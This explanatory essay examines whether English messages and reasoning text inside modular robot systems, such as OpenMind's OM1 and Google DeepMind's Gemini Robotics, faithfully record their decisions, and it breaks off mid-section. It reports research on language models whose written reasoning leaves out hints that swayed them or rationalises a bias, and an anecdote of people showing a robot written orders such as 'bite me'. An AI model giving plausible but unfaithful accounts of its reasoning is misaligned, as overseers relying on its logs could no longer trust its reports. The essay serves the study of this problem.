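# Are the English messages between a robot's modules faithful records of its decisions?

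## What English messages pass between a robot's modules, and what do developers claim for them?

Some robots run on several AI models that pass messages to each other in English. One model writes a description of the scene from camera images, another uses the description to write what the robot should do next, and a third turns that sentence into movement. Engineers call such software modular, and a *module* is any part of it with its own job, such as seeing, planning or moving. People can read the messages while the robot is running, or store them and check them after something has gone wrong. Some developers claim that reading the messages shows people why a robot did what it did. But a readable message isn't necessarily an accurate explanation, because a robot's software can produce a clear and sensible sentence that had little to do with what the motors then did.

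A large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind chatbots, has learned from a very large body of writing to continue a text one word or piece of a word at a time. A vision-language model (VLM) accepts images as well as text and produces text, so it can caption a photograph. A vision-language-action model (VLA) also accepts images and text but produces robot movement. In its model card for a VLA called Gemini Robotics On-Device, Google DeepMind (2026) lists the inputs as text, images and the robot's numerical readings of its own body. The output is also numerical.

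Many of these models can write *reasoning text* before they answer or move. This text, also called chain of thought or a thinking trace, works through the problem and becomes part of the model's own input for whatever it produces next. A *message* is English text that one module sends and another receives as input, and a *message log* is the stored sequence of messages with their times and senders. Reasoning text stays inside the model that wrote it unless a developer has arranged to forward it. Much of the direct evidence on robots concerns reasoning text inside a single model, and it may or may not carry over to messages between separate models.

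Two modules come up often. The *planner* decides what the robot should do next and states that decision in English. The *controller* turns an instruction and sensor data into movement.

### A request in OpenMind's software

OpenMind, a San Francisco startup, has built OM1, its open-source operating system for robots, around English messages. The documentation page *Architecture* lists OM1's layers in order.

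If someone at a kitchen table asks the robot for the red apple, the request first passes through a layer of captioning models. A speech recogniser writes out the request, and a VLM describes what the camera shows, perhaps a person standing next to a table with fruit on it. Other converters produce text about the battery, the robot's location and the readings from the laser scanner that measures distances. These short texts go onto a shared channel that OpenMind calls the natural language data bus, which collects them for later modules. A module called the state fuser then combines them into one paragraph about the robot's surroundings, including who is nearby and what they have just asked for.

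The paragraph goes to the planner, which in OM1 is typically a set of three or more language models running at different speeds. A small model handles anything urgent and should start responding within about 300 milliseconds. A larger "core" model does the longer planning and takes about two seconds. A third model, the coach, writes a critique of how the robot is getting on with people every 30 seconds and passes it to the core model. The core model might then output "pick up the red apple with your left hand", the documentation's example of a decision. This is the last message in English, because the final layer, the hardware abstraction layer, converts it into a sequence of commands for the motors in the arm and gripper.

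*A Paragraph is All It Takes* (Zhong, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes an early version that OpenMind ran on a Unitree Go2, a commercial four-legged robot. About once a second, its fuser put "You see" before the VLM's caption and "You heard this" before the transcribed speech, then joined the two. The whole bus carried around 40 bits per second, so nearly everything the camera recorded was left out of the messages. The planner's prompt also included an instruction to behave like a friendly dog and some rules in plain English, which the robot downloaded from the Ethereum blockchain so that anyone could inspect them. The planner's output had to fit a fixed grammar, and the movement module matched each command, such as "forward", "turn left" or "stretch", to a ready-made motion.

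In this robot, the command word determined which motion ran, because the movement module had no other input. The word doesn't explain why the planner produced "turn left" rather than "forward", and the planner's inputs don't fully explain it either. The team typically ran the language models at a temperature of 0.9, which lets the same input yield different outputs, and they say that the written rules strongly influence the robot's behaviour without determining it.

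### Gemini Robotics 1.5 and the London suitcase

Google DeepMind's design uses a far more capable model to control the robot's movement. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (Gemini Robotics Team, 2025) describes two models that work as a pair, which the company introduced in September 2025. The planner, which the team call the orchestrator, is a VLM named Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 (ER stands for "embodied reasoning", meaning reasoning about physical space and objects). It interacts with the user, looks things up on the web if necessary, breaks the task into steps and judges when each step is complete. The controller is a VLA named Gemini Robotics 1.5. The orchestrator calls it as a tool, much as a program calls a function, and passes it an instruction in free-form English.

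The team's example is a request to pack a suitcase for a trip to London. With the user's permission, the orchestrator fetches the travel itinerary and a weather forecast, works out which clothes are suitable, and writes a plan. The plan includes the instruction "pack the rain jacket into the luggage", which the VLA receives as a message. The VLA then splits the instruction into steps that each take a few seconds, such as picking the jacket up from the wardrobe. It can execute these steps directly or split them again into what the team call an inner monologue of basic motions, such as "move the gripper to the left" and "close the gripper". The VLA adds this reasoning text to its own context window, the material it works from at any moment, and then outputs the movement.

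A log of the messages alone would therefore include little besides the rain jacket. The developer would also have to store the orchestrator's web searches and reasoning text to have a record of the forecast that led to the jacket, and the VLA's reasoning text to have a record of the gripper's move to the left.

The team print actual messages from a run in which a humanoid robot packs objects into a white bag. Each entry has a "next step" and a "motion description". In one, the next step is to pick up a yellow tennis ball with the left hand, and the motion description has the left arm moving forward. Other motion descriptions take several lines to cover the wrists, gaze and turn of the body. When a water bottle slips out of the right hand and lands near the left, the next entry is about picking it up with the left hand, and the robot tries again that way. The team chose this single run as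 an illustration. It is impressive, and it reads as though the text were steering the robot.

There is some evidence that the text contributes to the movement. When the team switched reasoning on, the robots made clearly more progress on tasks with several steps. The team's explanation is that a model struggles to turn "sort the clothes by colour" straight into motion, but can fairly easily turn it into short verbal steps and then turn each step into motion. If that is right, the text helps produce the movement. But the VLA still uses the original instruction and the camera images as well as the text it has just written, so we can't tell from a better average score which of these led to any particular movement.

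The orchestrator's messages also affect whether tasks succeed, at least in aggregate. When the team kept the VLA but replaced the specialised orchestrator with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose model, the failure rate on long tasks rose from 22% to 44.5%. Most of the increase came from planning failures, which rose from 9% to 25.5%. The team define a planning failure as a wrong plan or a wrong instruction to the VLA.

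### What Google's 2026 models send each other

It is less clear whether the newer Gemini models still work this way. Google DeepMind released a new VLA, Gemini Robotics 2, and a new planner, Gemini Robotics ER 2, on 30 July 2026. In the announcement, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, Parada (2026) writes that ER 2 "coordinates with the VLA" and tracks progress until the task is done, but she doesn't specify what form the coordination takes. Google DeepMind's product page, *Gemini Robotics*, describes the two models as operating "as one powerful and versatile system" but doesn't explain how they exchange information.

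According to Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), the planner accepts text, images, video and audio but outputs only text, so anything it sends to a controller must be text, though not necessarily English prose. In Google's developer guide, *Robotics with streaming*, programmers declare each of the robot's abilities as a tool with a name, a description and a list of parameters. The planner requests an action by sending a *tool call*, a structured message that contains the tool's name and the values to use, and the robot's software sends back a response. According to Hansen and Xu's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), developers can declare VLAs and navigation software as tools.

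How much English a call contains depends on the tool. One sample in Google's streaming guide sends the planner a camera frame every second together with a fixed prompt, the "heartbeat". The planner should call `ack` if the current step is going well, or `run_instruction` with the next step if the current one is complete. The next step is presumably a phrase much like the one about the rain jacket. Another sample tool, `send_message`, speaks a sentence aloud and delivers it to the user or to a second robot.

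In a different example, from Google's *Task orchestration*, no English passes between the planner and the arm. ER 2 receives a photograph and a request to put a blue block into an orange bowl. It responds with calls to a `move` function, each containing two coordinates and a setting for height, and calls to a second function that opens or closes the gripper. A log of these calls would show exactly where the planner sent the arm but would contain no reasons. The model writes English only at the end, in a summary that includes "I have completed the task of picking up the blue block".

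No block has moved, because Google's sample robot is a stand-in that prints a line for each command and always returns "success". The program never gives the model a second photograph. This is normal for demonstration code, but a real robot whose software returned "success" when an action had failed could lead the planner to produce the same confident sentence.

On 10 November 2026 Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics 2.5, which Parada (2026) introduces as the company's most capable VLA. A VLA takes in language by definition, but the label doesn't specify whether that language comes from a planner or a person, or whether the model writes its own reasoning text. It is a reasonable guess, but only a guess, that Gemini Robotics 2 and 2.5 receive English instructions from a planner, as version 1.5 did.

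### Five kinds of text

It helps to sort the text in these systems by the job it does, because each kind can go wrong in its own way.

| Kind | Who writes it, and for whom | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scene description | A captioning model or fuser, for the planner | "You see a person" |
| Instruction | The planner, for the controller | "pack the rain jacket into the luggage" |
| Reasoning text | Any of the models, for its own later output | "move the gripper to the left" |
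| Progress report | The robot's software or the planner, for the planner or the user | The summary about the blue block |
| Explanation given afterwards | A model, for a person who asks | An answer to "why do you not avoid it?" |

A scene description can be true or false, but an instruction is an order, so the test is whether the controller carried it out. Sometimes only the wording distinguishes the two. When OpenMind showed its robot dogs in public, people held up phones with orders such as "bite me" on the screen. Zhong and colleagues report that the VLM's caption described a human showing those words on a phone. The planner therefore received the order as part of a description, and it didn't follow it.

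Systems produce progress reports in different ways. In Gemini Robotics 1.5, the orchestrator itself evaluates whether a step has succeeded, while in Google's block example, the robot's software returns a status and the planner writes its summary from that status.

Unlike the other messages, the model writes an explanation after the movement is over. The best example is again from OpenMind's dog. Zhong and colleagues fed laser scanner readings to a language model with the dog prompt, expecting it to steer around obstacles, but it turned towards them. When they asked why it did not avoid a dangerous object 32 centimetres to its left, the model answered, in character, that it was trying to smell the object to confirm whether it was dangerous. The team then added context to the readings, such as that a human 32 centimetres away looked scared, which they describe as the fix.

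The answer could be right, since the prompt asked for a dog and dogs do go up to things and sniff them. But the question had already supplied the word "dangerous", and a language model playing a dog would probably give a dog-like reason whatever had caused the turn. The model might instead have handled bare distance readings badly, in which case the extra context would have helped just as much. The team could have checked by running the same readings without the dog prompt, but they describe only the fix.

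### The transparency claims

Zhong and colleagues make the earliest and boldest claim, that English between the models "allowed the robot's reasoning and decision making to be directly observed by humans". They chose English partly for this reason, noting that language models can also exchange information in forms that people can't read. As evidence, they report that users could follow the messages in real time, and they point to a "strong logical link" between an observation like "You see a person" and the output "I want to sniff the human". They add that people can understand and debug unexpected behaviour "by simply asking the robots to explain their decisions and actions".

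The team observed all this while running the robot but measured none of it, and they call their report interim. The logical link is the weakest part, because a reader finds it by comparing two sentences, and it would be there whether or not the first caused the second. A model instructed to be a dog might output that it wants to sniff the human after very little prompting.

Jan Liphardt, OpenMind's founder and chief executive and one of the paper's authors, put the case to a general audience in an October 2025 commentary for Fortune, *How do you trust a robot you've never met?* (Liphardt, 2025). He writes that the company's modules talk to each other in plain language and that "we log their thinking so humans can audit decisions". Auditing goes further than watching the messages, since it treats the log as evidence. He also writes that when a robot makes a mistake, such as dropping a tomato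 that belonged on the counter, people "should be able to ask why" and get an answer that makes sense to them.

The word "should" makes that second statement an aim, and an answer can be understandable without being correct. The tomato is also an awkward example. The log would show it if the planner told the robot to let go too early. But if the gripper closed a little too loosely, the cause would be in the motor commands, which are below the last English sentence in OpenMind's own architecture. A language model asked about it would have to rely on whatever readings reached it as text.

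Google DeepMind's wording is more careful. The Gemini Robotics Team writes that reasoning in natural language "makes the robot's behavior more interpretable to the user", and that people can read the text to "inspect its planned actions and predict its next steps", which the team believes improves both trust and safety. The team presents this as "qualitative evidence", separate from the measured gains in task performance. Parada (2025) words the claim a little more loosely in the company's announcement, *Gemini Robotics 1.5 brings AI agents into the physical world*, writing that the model "shows its process" and can explain its thinking in natural language, "making its decisions more transparent". Google DeepMind states on its product page that the 2026 model, Gemini Robotics 2, "can explain its approach while performing an action".

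The claim about predicting next steps would be the easiest of these to test. Researchers could show people the text, ask them what the robot will do next, and count how often they are right. Google DeepMind offers the example of the humanoid with the white bag, but no such count. Google DeepMind is mostly describing reasoning text inside one VLA, while OpenMind is describing messages between separate models, so good evidence for one company's claim would not automatically support the other's.

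## What would make a message a faithful record of a decision?

Whether OpenMind and Google DeepMind are right depends on a distinction from language research. An explanation is *plausible* if people find it convincing, and *faithful* if it reflects what produced the output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that confusing the two is dangerous. Their example is a judge who receives a program's prediction about whether someone will reoffend, together with an explanation. A convincing explanation that is wrong about how the program reached its prediction may be the worst case, because the judge will rely on it.

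People can't tell whether an explanation is faithful by reading it. As Jacovi and Goldberg point out, anyone who could recognise the true explanation would already understand the model and wouldn't need one. They also argue that usefulness doesn't prove faithfulness, using an invented system that marks random ordinary words as important when its output is right and random punctuation marks when its output is wrong. Users would do better with this system because the nicer-looking explanations come with the right answers, but the highlights have nothing to do with how it works. A robot's messages could likewise be useful without being faithful if, for example, they tended to become garbled shortly before a fall.

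Jacovi and Goldberg also expect perfect faithfulness to be a "unicorn", since an explanation is an approximation that always loses something. They ask for ways to measure whether an explanation is faithful enough for a particular use. Researchers still haven't agreed on a measure. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that accepted measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. One measure keeps only the words that an explanation picks out as important and checks whether the model's prediction stays the same. Another deletes those words and checks whether the prediction changes. If either of two words is enough to get an email marked as spam, an explanation that names only one of them does well on the first check and badly on the second. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that "faithful"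 is an incompletely specified requirement, which people have to complete based on what they need the explanation for.

### Four separate properties

For messages between a robot's modules, it helps to break the requirement into four:

- The text is *grounded*: it is true of the scene that the robot's sensors recorded.
- The action *depends* on the text: changing the text and nothing else would change the action.
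- There is no decisive *bypass*: no information that settles the action gets to it without passing through the text.
- The text gives the sender's *real reasons*: it identifies what led the sending module to produce this output and not another.

A kitchen robot could have any one of these without the other three.

Suppose a captioning model correctly writes "There is a tomato on the counter". The controller relies on its own camera to pick up the tomato, and would have done the same if the caption had been blank. The caption is grounded, but it isn't a faithful record of the controller's decision.

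Suppose the planner sends "the cup is on the left" when the cup is on the right. The arm swings left because of the message, even though the message is false. The controller then uses its camera to guide the hand to a bowl, so the camera images determine what the robot picks up. The message also gives no reason for any of the robot's actions.

A system can also have no bypass and no dependence. The movement module in OpenMind's robot dog received only a command word. If a bug made that module run "stretch" for every word, no information about the room could bypass the text, but the dog would stretch even when the planner sent "forward", so the text wouldn't affect its movement.

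Suppose a speech recogniser turns "leave the tomato" into "slice the tomato". The planner writes "pick up the tomato, because the user wants it sliced". That is the planner's real reason for choosing the instruction, but it is wrong about what the user wants. The controller, meanwhile, has picked up tomatoes in so many training scenes that it would have grasped this one whatever the message was.

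Real reasons are easy to confuse with good reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* gives the example of a government that taxes sugary drinks. The tax may help reduce child obesity, which is a reason in its favour, but the real motive may be that people in the government hold shares in a low-sugar drinks firm. For software such as a robot's planner, "real reasons" can only mean the inputs and computations that produced the output. The message "Use the left hand, because it is nearer the apple" may give a true and sensible reason even if the planner chose the left hand because most of its training examples used the left hand.

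*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes work that traced how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. The model combined something like a lookup table, for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, with other computations. When researchers asked how it had found the answer, it described the schoolbook method instead.

Barez and colleagues count reasoning text as faithful only if it is sound (it follows correct standards of reasoning), causally relevant (the answer would change if someone reversed a statement in it) and complete (it discloses everything relevant that caused the answer). Soundness is a poor fit for investigating robots, because if a robot drops a glass due to a faulty inference, the most useful record would contain that inference.

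Researchers also disagree about whether a faithful record must be complete. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that much of the text researchers have called unfaithful is merely incomplete. In its experiments, text that never mentioned a hint in the question could still carry part of the hint's influence to the answer. Leaving out a reason therefore doesn't show that the text had no effect on the answer.

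### What each kind of text needs

Which of the four properties a message must have depends on what the message is for and what someone hopes to learn from it later.

| Kind of text | Grounded? | Must the next step depend on it? | Is a bypass a problem? | Real reasons? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene description | Yes | Yes, if it is to explain the planner's choice | Yes, if the planner also receives images | No |
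| Instruction | Only in what it assumes, such as that there is a tomato | Yes | Yes, if the camera can settle what the instruction was meant to settle | Only if developers offer it as an explanation |
| Reasoning text | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Progress report | Yes | Yes, if the planner uses it to choose the next step | Yes, if the planner has another way to check | No |
| Explanation given afterwards | Yes | Impossible, since the movement is over | It should mention any bypass that mattered | Yes |

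The instruction row matters most for message logs. An instruction can cause the robot's movement without showing why the planner chose it. For example, the message about the rain jacket left out the weather forecast the planner based it on.

### The formula for a layered robot

In *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026), Hu, Shridhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind give one formula for robots that have a planner above a controller, a group in which they include Gemini Robotics 1.5. The planner draws an instruction *l* from its observations and the user's task. The controller then draws an action *a* from *l* and the current observation. "Draws" is literal here, because each model gives probabilities to many possible outputs and one of them gets picked. In simplified notation:

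P(*a* | observations, task) = Σ P(*a* | current observation, *l*) × P(*l* | observations, task)

The sum runs over every instruction *l* that the planner might have written.

The task appears only in the planner's part of the formula, which helps anyone reading a log. The user's request can affect the movement only through the instruction. Earlier camera recordings are limited in the same way, except where the past has left a visible trace, such as an open drawer. *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes a household robot model from the company Physical Intelligence that follows the same principle. Its movements depend on the current observation and a short subtask such as "pick up the plate", but not directly on the overall request to put away the dishes. A single model produces both the subtask and the movement, so the subtask counts as reasoning text and not as a message between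 modules.

The controller receives the current observation as well as the English instruction, so what the camera records can shape the movement without ever appearing in the messages. Practical robots need this direct input, since "pick up the tomato" doesn't contain the tomato's position. The controller also acts many times on each instruction, with a fresh observation each time, so one line in the log may cover a long series of movements.

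This is harmless when the instruction determines which object to pick up and the camera shows only where it is. But sometimes the camera image is enough to determine both. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) removed the instructions from three controllers trained on LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tasks. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell only from 97.1% to 69.1%, and that of π0.5 from 96.9% to 51.7%. The older π0 fell much further, from 94.2% to 18.5%. *LangForce* (2026) reports an even smaller gap on 24 simulated tasks, where a controller that learned from images alone succeeded 44.6% of the time, compared with 47.8% for a version that received instructions.

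A controller can succeed without instructions when each scene is paired with a familiar task. In one group of LIBERO tasks, the scene stays the same and mainly the goal changes. Without instructions, the success rates of OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 on these tasks dropped to about 10%. So a high success rate on ordinary tasks is weak evidence that the controller used the instruction.

*APT* (2026) explains mathematically why training leads to this. Call the image *v*, and suppose that in the training data the image nearly gives away the instruction, so that only a small uncertainty ε remains about which instruction goes with it. Then:

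*I*(*a*; *l* | *v*) ≤ *H*(*l* | *v*) ≤ ε

*H*(*l* | *v*) is the uncertainty about the instruction for someone who has the image, and *I*(*a*; *l* | *v*) is how much the instruction adds to a prediction of the action. The instruction can't add more than that uncertainty. When the uncertainty is small, a controller that ignores the instruction predicts the training movements almost as well as one that uses it. *APT* argues that training tends towards ignoring the instruction because that solution is simpler. This doesn't follow from the inequality, but the results from Fang and colleagues fit it well.

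### Text that helps and text that explains

Engineers usually judge text by whether the robot does better with it. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (July 2026), Foutter, Cercola and colleagues call text *functional* if it improves performance, and *faithful* only if it reflects how the model selects its action. They were writing about reasoning text inside a single driving model, but the distinction applies equally well to messages.

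Training on written reasoning can help a robot even if it writes none before it moves. In *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning*, Chen, Belkhale and colleagues (2025) trained robot models on examples with written reasoning, randomly left the reasoning out of some examples, and then ran the models without having them write any. On LIBERO-90, a set of simulated tasks, this version succeeded about 90% of the time, roughly as often as a version that wrote out its reasoning before moving. Much of the benefit must therefore have come from what the model learned during training. But in tests on a real robot, the version that wrote out its reasoning did best, so the written text may also help beyond its effect on training.

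A faithful message can also record a bad decision. If a planner instructs the robot to hold a knife by the blade, and gives the inference that actually produced that instruction, the message is faithful even though the instruction is dangerous.

Foutter and colleagues then define faithfulness formally. In an ordinary reasoning model, the text *z* comes from the observation *o*, and the action comes from both:

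P(*a*, *z* | *o*) = P(*z* | *o*) × P(*a* | *z*, *o*)

The *o* in the last term is the bypass again. Their strict version removes it. Their driving model writes a scene description *z*₁, a justification *z*₂ and a decision *z*₃ such as "lane keeping", and in a faithful model each piece would depend only on the piece before it:

P(*a*, *z* | *o*) = P(*z*₁ | *o*) × P(*z*₂ | *z*₁) × P(*z*₃ | *z*₂) × P(*a* | *z*₃)

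The observation now comes in once, at the start, and everything that matters has to travel through the text from there.

To find out whether a real model works like this, someone has to intervene. The notation *do*(*z*) means overwriting the text by hand while leaving the observation alone, which is different from waiting for the model to write other text in some other scene. For the driving decision, the requirement is:

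P(*a* | *do*(*z*₃ = new decision), *o*, *z*₁, *z*₂) = P(*a* | new decision)

If an experimenter changes "lane keeping" to "turn right", the car's planned path must turn right, and the camera view must not be able to steer it back into the lane. If the experimenter overwrites an earlier piece, the model rewrites the later pieces, and the path must follow the new versions. Foutter and colleagues call a model that meets this requirement at every step *mechanistically faithful*.

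Taken literally, the standard is too strict for nearly any robot. "Turn right" doesn't contain the curve of the road, and "pick up the tomato" doesn't contain the tomato's position. A more realistic requirement is that the text should answer the questions people will bring to the log, such as which object or which direction, while the camera images can supply the rest. Messages between modules have one practical advantage over reasoning text, because a developer can replace a sentence as it passes between modules without changing either module.

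### Why agreement isn't enough

Interventions are impractical to run throughout training, so Foutter and colleagues also define a weaker standard, *behavioural faithfulness*, which needs only recorded text and movements. A judge checks five pairs for agreement:

- the observation and the scene description;
- the scene description and the justification;
- the justification and the decision;
- the decision and the movement;
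- the justification and the movement.

Each pair scores 1 or 0, and the total is the product of these scores, so a single contradiction makes it 0. Foutter and colleagues later use a learned version of this check to train a driving model.

They prove that a mechanistically faithful model would always score 1 if the judge were perfect. Agreement between the text and the movement, or *consistency*, is therefore necessary for faithfulness, and a contradiction is evidence that something is wrong. Agreement isn't sufficient, though, because a model could work out its movement from the camera alone and also write text that matches the movement perfectly.

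*On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) likewise argues that many tests presented as measures of a language model's faithfulness only compare the model's outputs with one another. In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) measured how much difference this makes. They had twelve language models write a checklist, a query or a similar structure before answering, on tasks where a fixed rule turns that structure into the answer. Then they edited the structure and asked for the answer again. When the task was to trace a short computer program, the largest model's answer matched its own trace 74% of the time, but it matched the trace both before and after the edit only 16% of the time.

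Those were language models, not robots, and they may sometimes have struggled to apply the rule. When Somov and colleagues had an external tool apply it, most of the problem went away. OpenMind's dog had a similar arrangement for turning command words into motions.

Some tests that intervene are still weak because they change the scene rather than the text. Mayumu, Deng and Mukala (2026), in *Is VLA Reasoning Faithful?*, blurred and partly covered the camera images that a driving model received. They counted a response as faithful if both the text and the planned path changed, and as a "silent failure" if only the path did. By this definition, 83.4% of responses were faithful. But the blurred image could have changed the text and the path separately. The model also wrote inconsistent explanations for 88 of 100 scenes when only the random seed changed, so many of the texts might have changed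 without any blurring. Mayumu and colleagues also measured grounding and agreement with the movement separately, which is more useful because a driving model can fail at only one of them.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a controller receives the message "pick up the tomato" in 100 scenes, each with a tomato and a cup on a table. It picks up the tomato in 95 of them. Experimenters then reset the scenes and change the message to "pick up the cup". The controller still picks up the tomato in 35 scenes.

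The effect of the message is the difference between the two:

P(tomato | *do*("tomato")) − P(tomato | *do*("cup")) = 0.95 − 0.35 = 0.60

Changing the word lowers the rate of tomato picks by 60 percentage points, so the action depends on the text. But in the 35 scenes where the controller still picked the tomato, its view of the table and habits from its training were enough to produce that action against the instruction. A log of the original runs would contain 95 matches between message and movement, and a reader couldn't tell which of them needed the word.

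Between 60 and 65 of the 95 original picks happened because of the word. The controller missed the tomato in only five of the original scenes, so at least 30 of the 35 picks in the second run must be in scenes where it had also picked the tomato the first time. This means that 30 to 35 of the original picks would have happened anyway. *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013) gives the general formula for the probability that an outcome would not have happened without its cause, and here it comes to between 63% and 68%. The simple count assumes that each scene always turns out the same way with the same message. If the controller behaves partly at random, the experimenters would have to run each scene several times.

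For a single tomato pick, an investigator could say that the word was probably necessary. Tian and Pearl mention that courts have often accepted something similar as grounds for legal responsibility, when an outcome is more than twice as likely with the suspected cause as without it. Here, a tomato pick is about 2.7 times as likely with the word as without it. But the investigator couldn't tell from the log whether this pick was one of the 60 or so that needed the word. The experiment also doesn't show why the planner asked for a tomato, and the experimenters would have to check separately whether the controller picked up the cup or nothing in the other 65 scenes.

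A whole robot has several such links. Suppose the scene description has to be true, the planner has to use it, the planner's stated reason has to be the real one, and the controller has to act on the instruction. If each link is sound 90% of the time and they fail independently, all four are sound about 66% of the time (0.9⁴). Real failures probably aren't independent, since a dark room could spoil both the description and the grasp. The true figure could be anywhere from 60%, if no two failures ever happened together, to 90%, if all four always did.

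## What has research on language models' chains of thought found, and does it carry over to messages?

Most tests of whether text reflects a decision come from research on language models that answer exam questions. Lanham, Chen and colleagues introduced several tests that researchers still use in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). They had a large language model reason in writing before answering multiple-choice questions, then altered the reasoning and asked for the answer again.

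### Cutting the reasoning short and inserting mistakes

One of their questions is about an invented people, the Huhulians. If 30% of them own at least one TV, and 24% of those own at least four, what percentage of all Huhulians own at least four? The model wrote that 24% of 30% is 7.2% and chose that option.

The team deleted all of the model's reasoning and asked it for an answer, then restored the first sentence and asked again, then the first two, and so on. If the model gives the same answer no matter how much of its reasoning is missing, the missing sentences probably didn't affect the answer.

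The team had another language model rewrite one sentence to include a mistake, deleted everything after it, and let the original model continue from there. In the TV question, the rewrite changed "24%" to "20%", and the model's answer depended on the altered text. It continued from the false figure, arrived at 6%, and chose 4.67% because 6% wasn't one of the options.

The scores below are roughly the share of answers that changed, averaged over the different places where the team cut or edited the reasoning.

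| Questions | Score after cutting | Score after a mistake | Accuracy without and with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra word problems | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28%, 43% |
| Logic problems | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42%, 43% |
| Exam questions in 57 subjects | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68%, 71% |
| Easy school science | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96%, 96% |

The model's answers depended heavily on its reasoning for algebra and hardly at all for easy science. The logic problems were unusual because the reasoning changed many answers but barely improved accuracy.

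The team also replaced the reasoning with rows of dots to test whether the model only needed extra computing time, but the dots didn't improve accuracy. Then they had the reasoning reworded to test whether the model was hiding information in its choice of words. Accuracy stayed about the same, so the benefit seems to have come from the ordinary meaning of the text.

After reasoning, the large model changed its answer less often than a model less than a tenth of its size did on seven of the eight sets of questions. This is probably because the large model could already answer many of the questions without writing anything. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent way to see how the model reached its answers. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) adds that even when an answer depends on the written reasoning, the model may also use reasoning that it never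 writes down.

### Planting a hint

Editing a chain of thought can't reveal a cause that it leaves out, so researchers add a known cause to the prompt. They ask a question with and without a hint that points to a particular option. In the cases where the hint changes the answer, they check whether the model's reasoning mentions the hint.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) ran this test on 12 reasoning models that anyone can download, using 498 exam questions and six kinds of hint, including a user's opinion and an answer the model had supposedly given earlier. Hints changed the model's answer in 10,276 cases. In these cases, ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash acknowledged the hint least often (39.7%) and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale most often (89.9%). Of the six kinds of hint, models acknowledged their own supposed earlier answers least often (35.5%). They acknowledged users' opinions 53.9% of the time.

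Young extended a 2025 study from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. According to Young, that study found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged influential hints only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. All these figures depend partly on how researchers score the text. When Young applied three scoring methods to the same 10,276 cases, the highest and lowest rates differed by 12.9 percentage points.

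The most important result for messages comes from comparing the thinking and answer text of the same models. A keyword search found an acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5% of the thinking text but only 28.6% of the answer text. A planner's message is more like the answer, because the planner sends it after it has finished reasoning. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress any mention of it. A more ordinary explanation is that answers are short and nobody asked the models to list their influences. Either way, a person who read only the answers would usually not find out about the hint.

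*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) measured how often a model mentioned a hint in its thinking but left it out of its answer. This happened in 72.2% of cases when the hint was the model's supposed earlier answer, and in 38.7% when it was a user's opinion.

Sometimes a calculation in the written reasoning obscures the model's use of a hint. Barez and colleagues describe a trigonometry problem that came with the hint "the answer is 4". Researchers traced the model's internal computation and found that it had worked backwards from 4 to choose an intermediate value, 0.8, that would lead there, although the written steps would have looked like ordinary working to a reader.

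*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* defends chains of thought that leave out a hint. It tests them by replacing the whole text with three dots, and counts the text as faithful if the answer changes. This is a fair test of whether the answer depends on the text, but someone investigating why a robot opened the wrong cupboard would still want to know about any hint the text left out.

### Unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions

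Planted hints are artificial, so *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) looked for the same problem in plainly worded questions. The researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It reasoned correctly about hemispheres and answered no in 198 of 200 attempts. When they asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, which it is, the model answered no in 126 of 200 attempts. In the example the paper prints, it ignored the hemispheres and argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

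Either piece of reasoning might convince someone who saw it alone, but the two together suggest that the model was biased towards answering "no" and generated an argument to fit.

The team tested 15 models on 4,834 such pairs, with ten answers to each question. They flagged a pair only if the model's accuracy on the two versions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the direction of the difference matched a general lean towards yes or no on that type of question. They flagged 13.49% of pairs for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04%, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking.

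These low rates are encouraging, but the test catches only strong and systematic contradictions. The cause of these contradictions is also uncertain. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that rewording a question might change which facts the model recalls, but they also found that part of the model's bias toward one answer was already present in its internal state before it began writing its reasoning.

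Those models are now old. Davies and Bearman (2026) reviewed what the leading developers had disclosed up to October 2026 in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. Anthropic's own tests still find unfaithful reasoning, though less of it in more powerful models. OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra suggests that its reasoning is less faithful in some situations than an earlier model's. No developer publishes a full set of tests. Davies and Bearman recommend using hints to detect reasoning that justifies an answer the model has already chosen, edits to detect text that gives the model room to compute but doesn't reflect the computation, and rewording to detect hidden codes.

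### Editing a checklist before the decision

*Breaking the Chain* is the closest that language-only research has come to studying a message between modules. Somov and colleagues edited a model's checklist or query and asked for its decision again. The original question stayed in the prompt, and a fixed rule determined the one correct decision after each edit.

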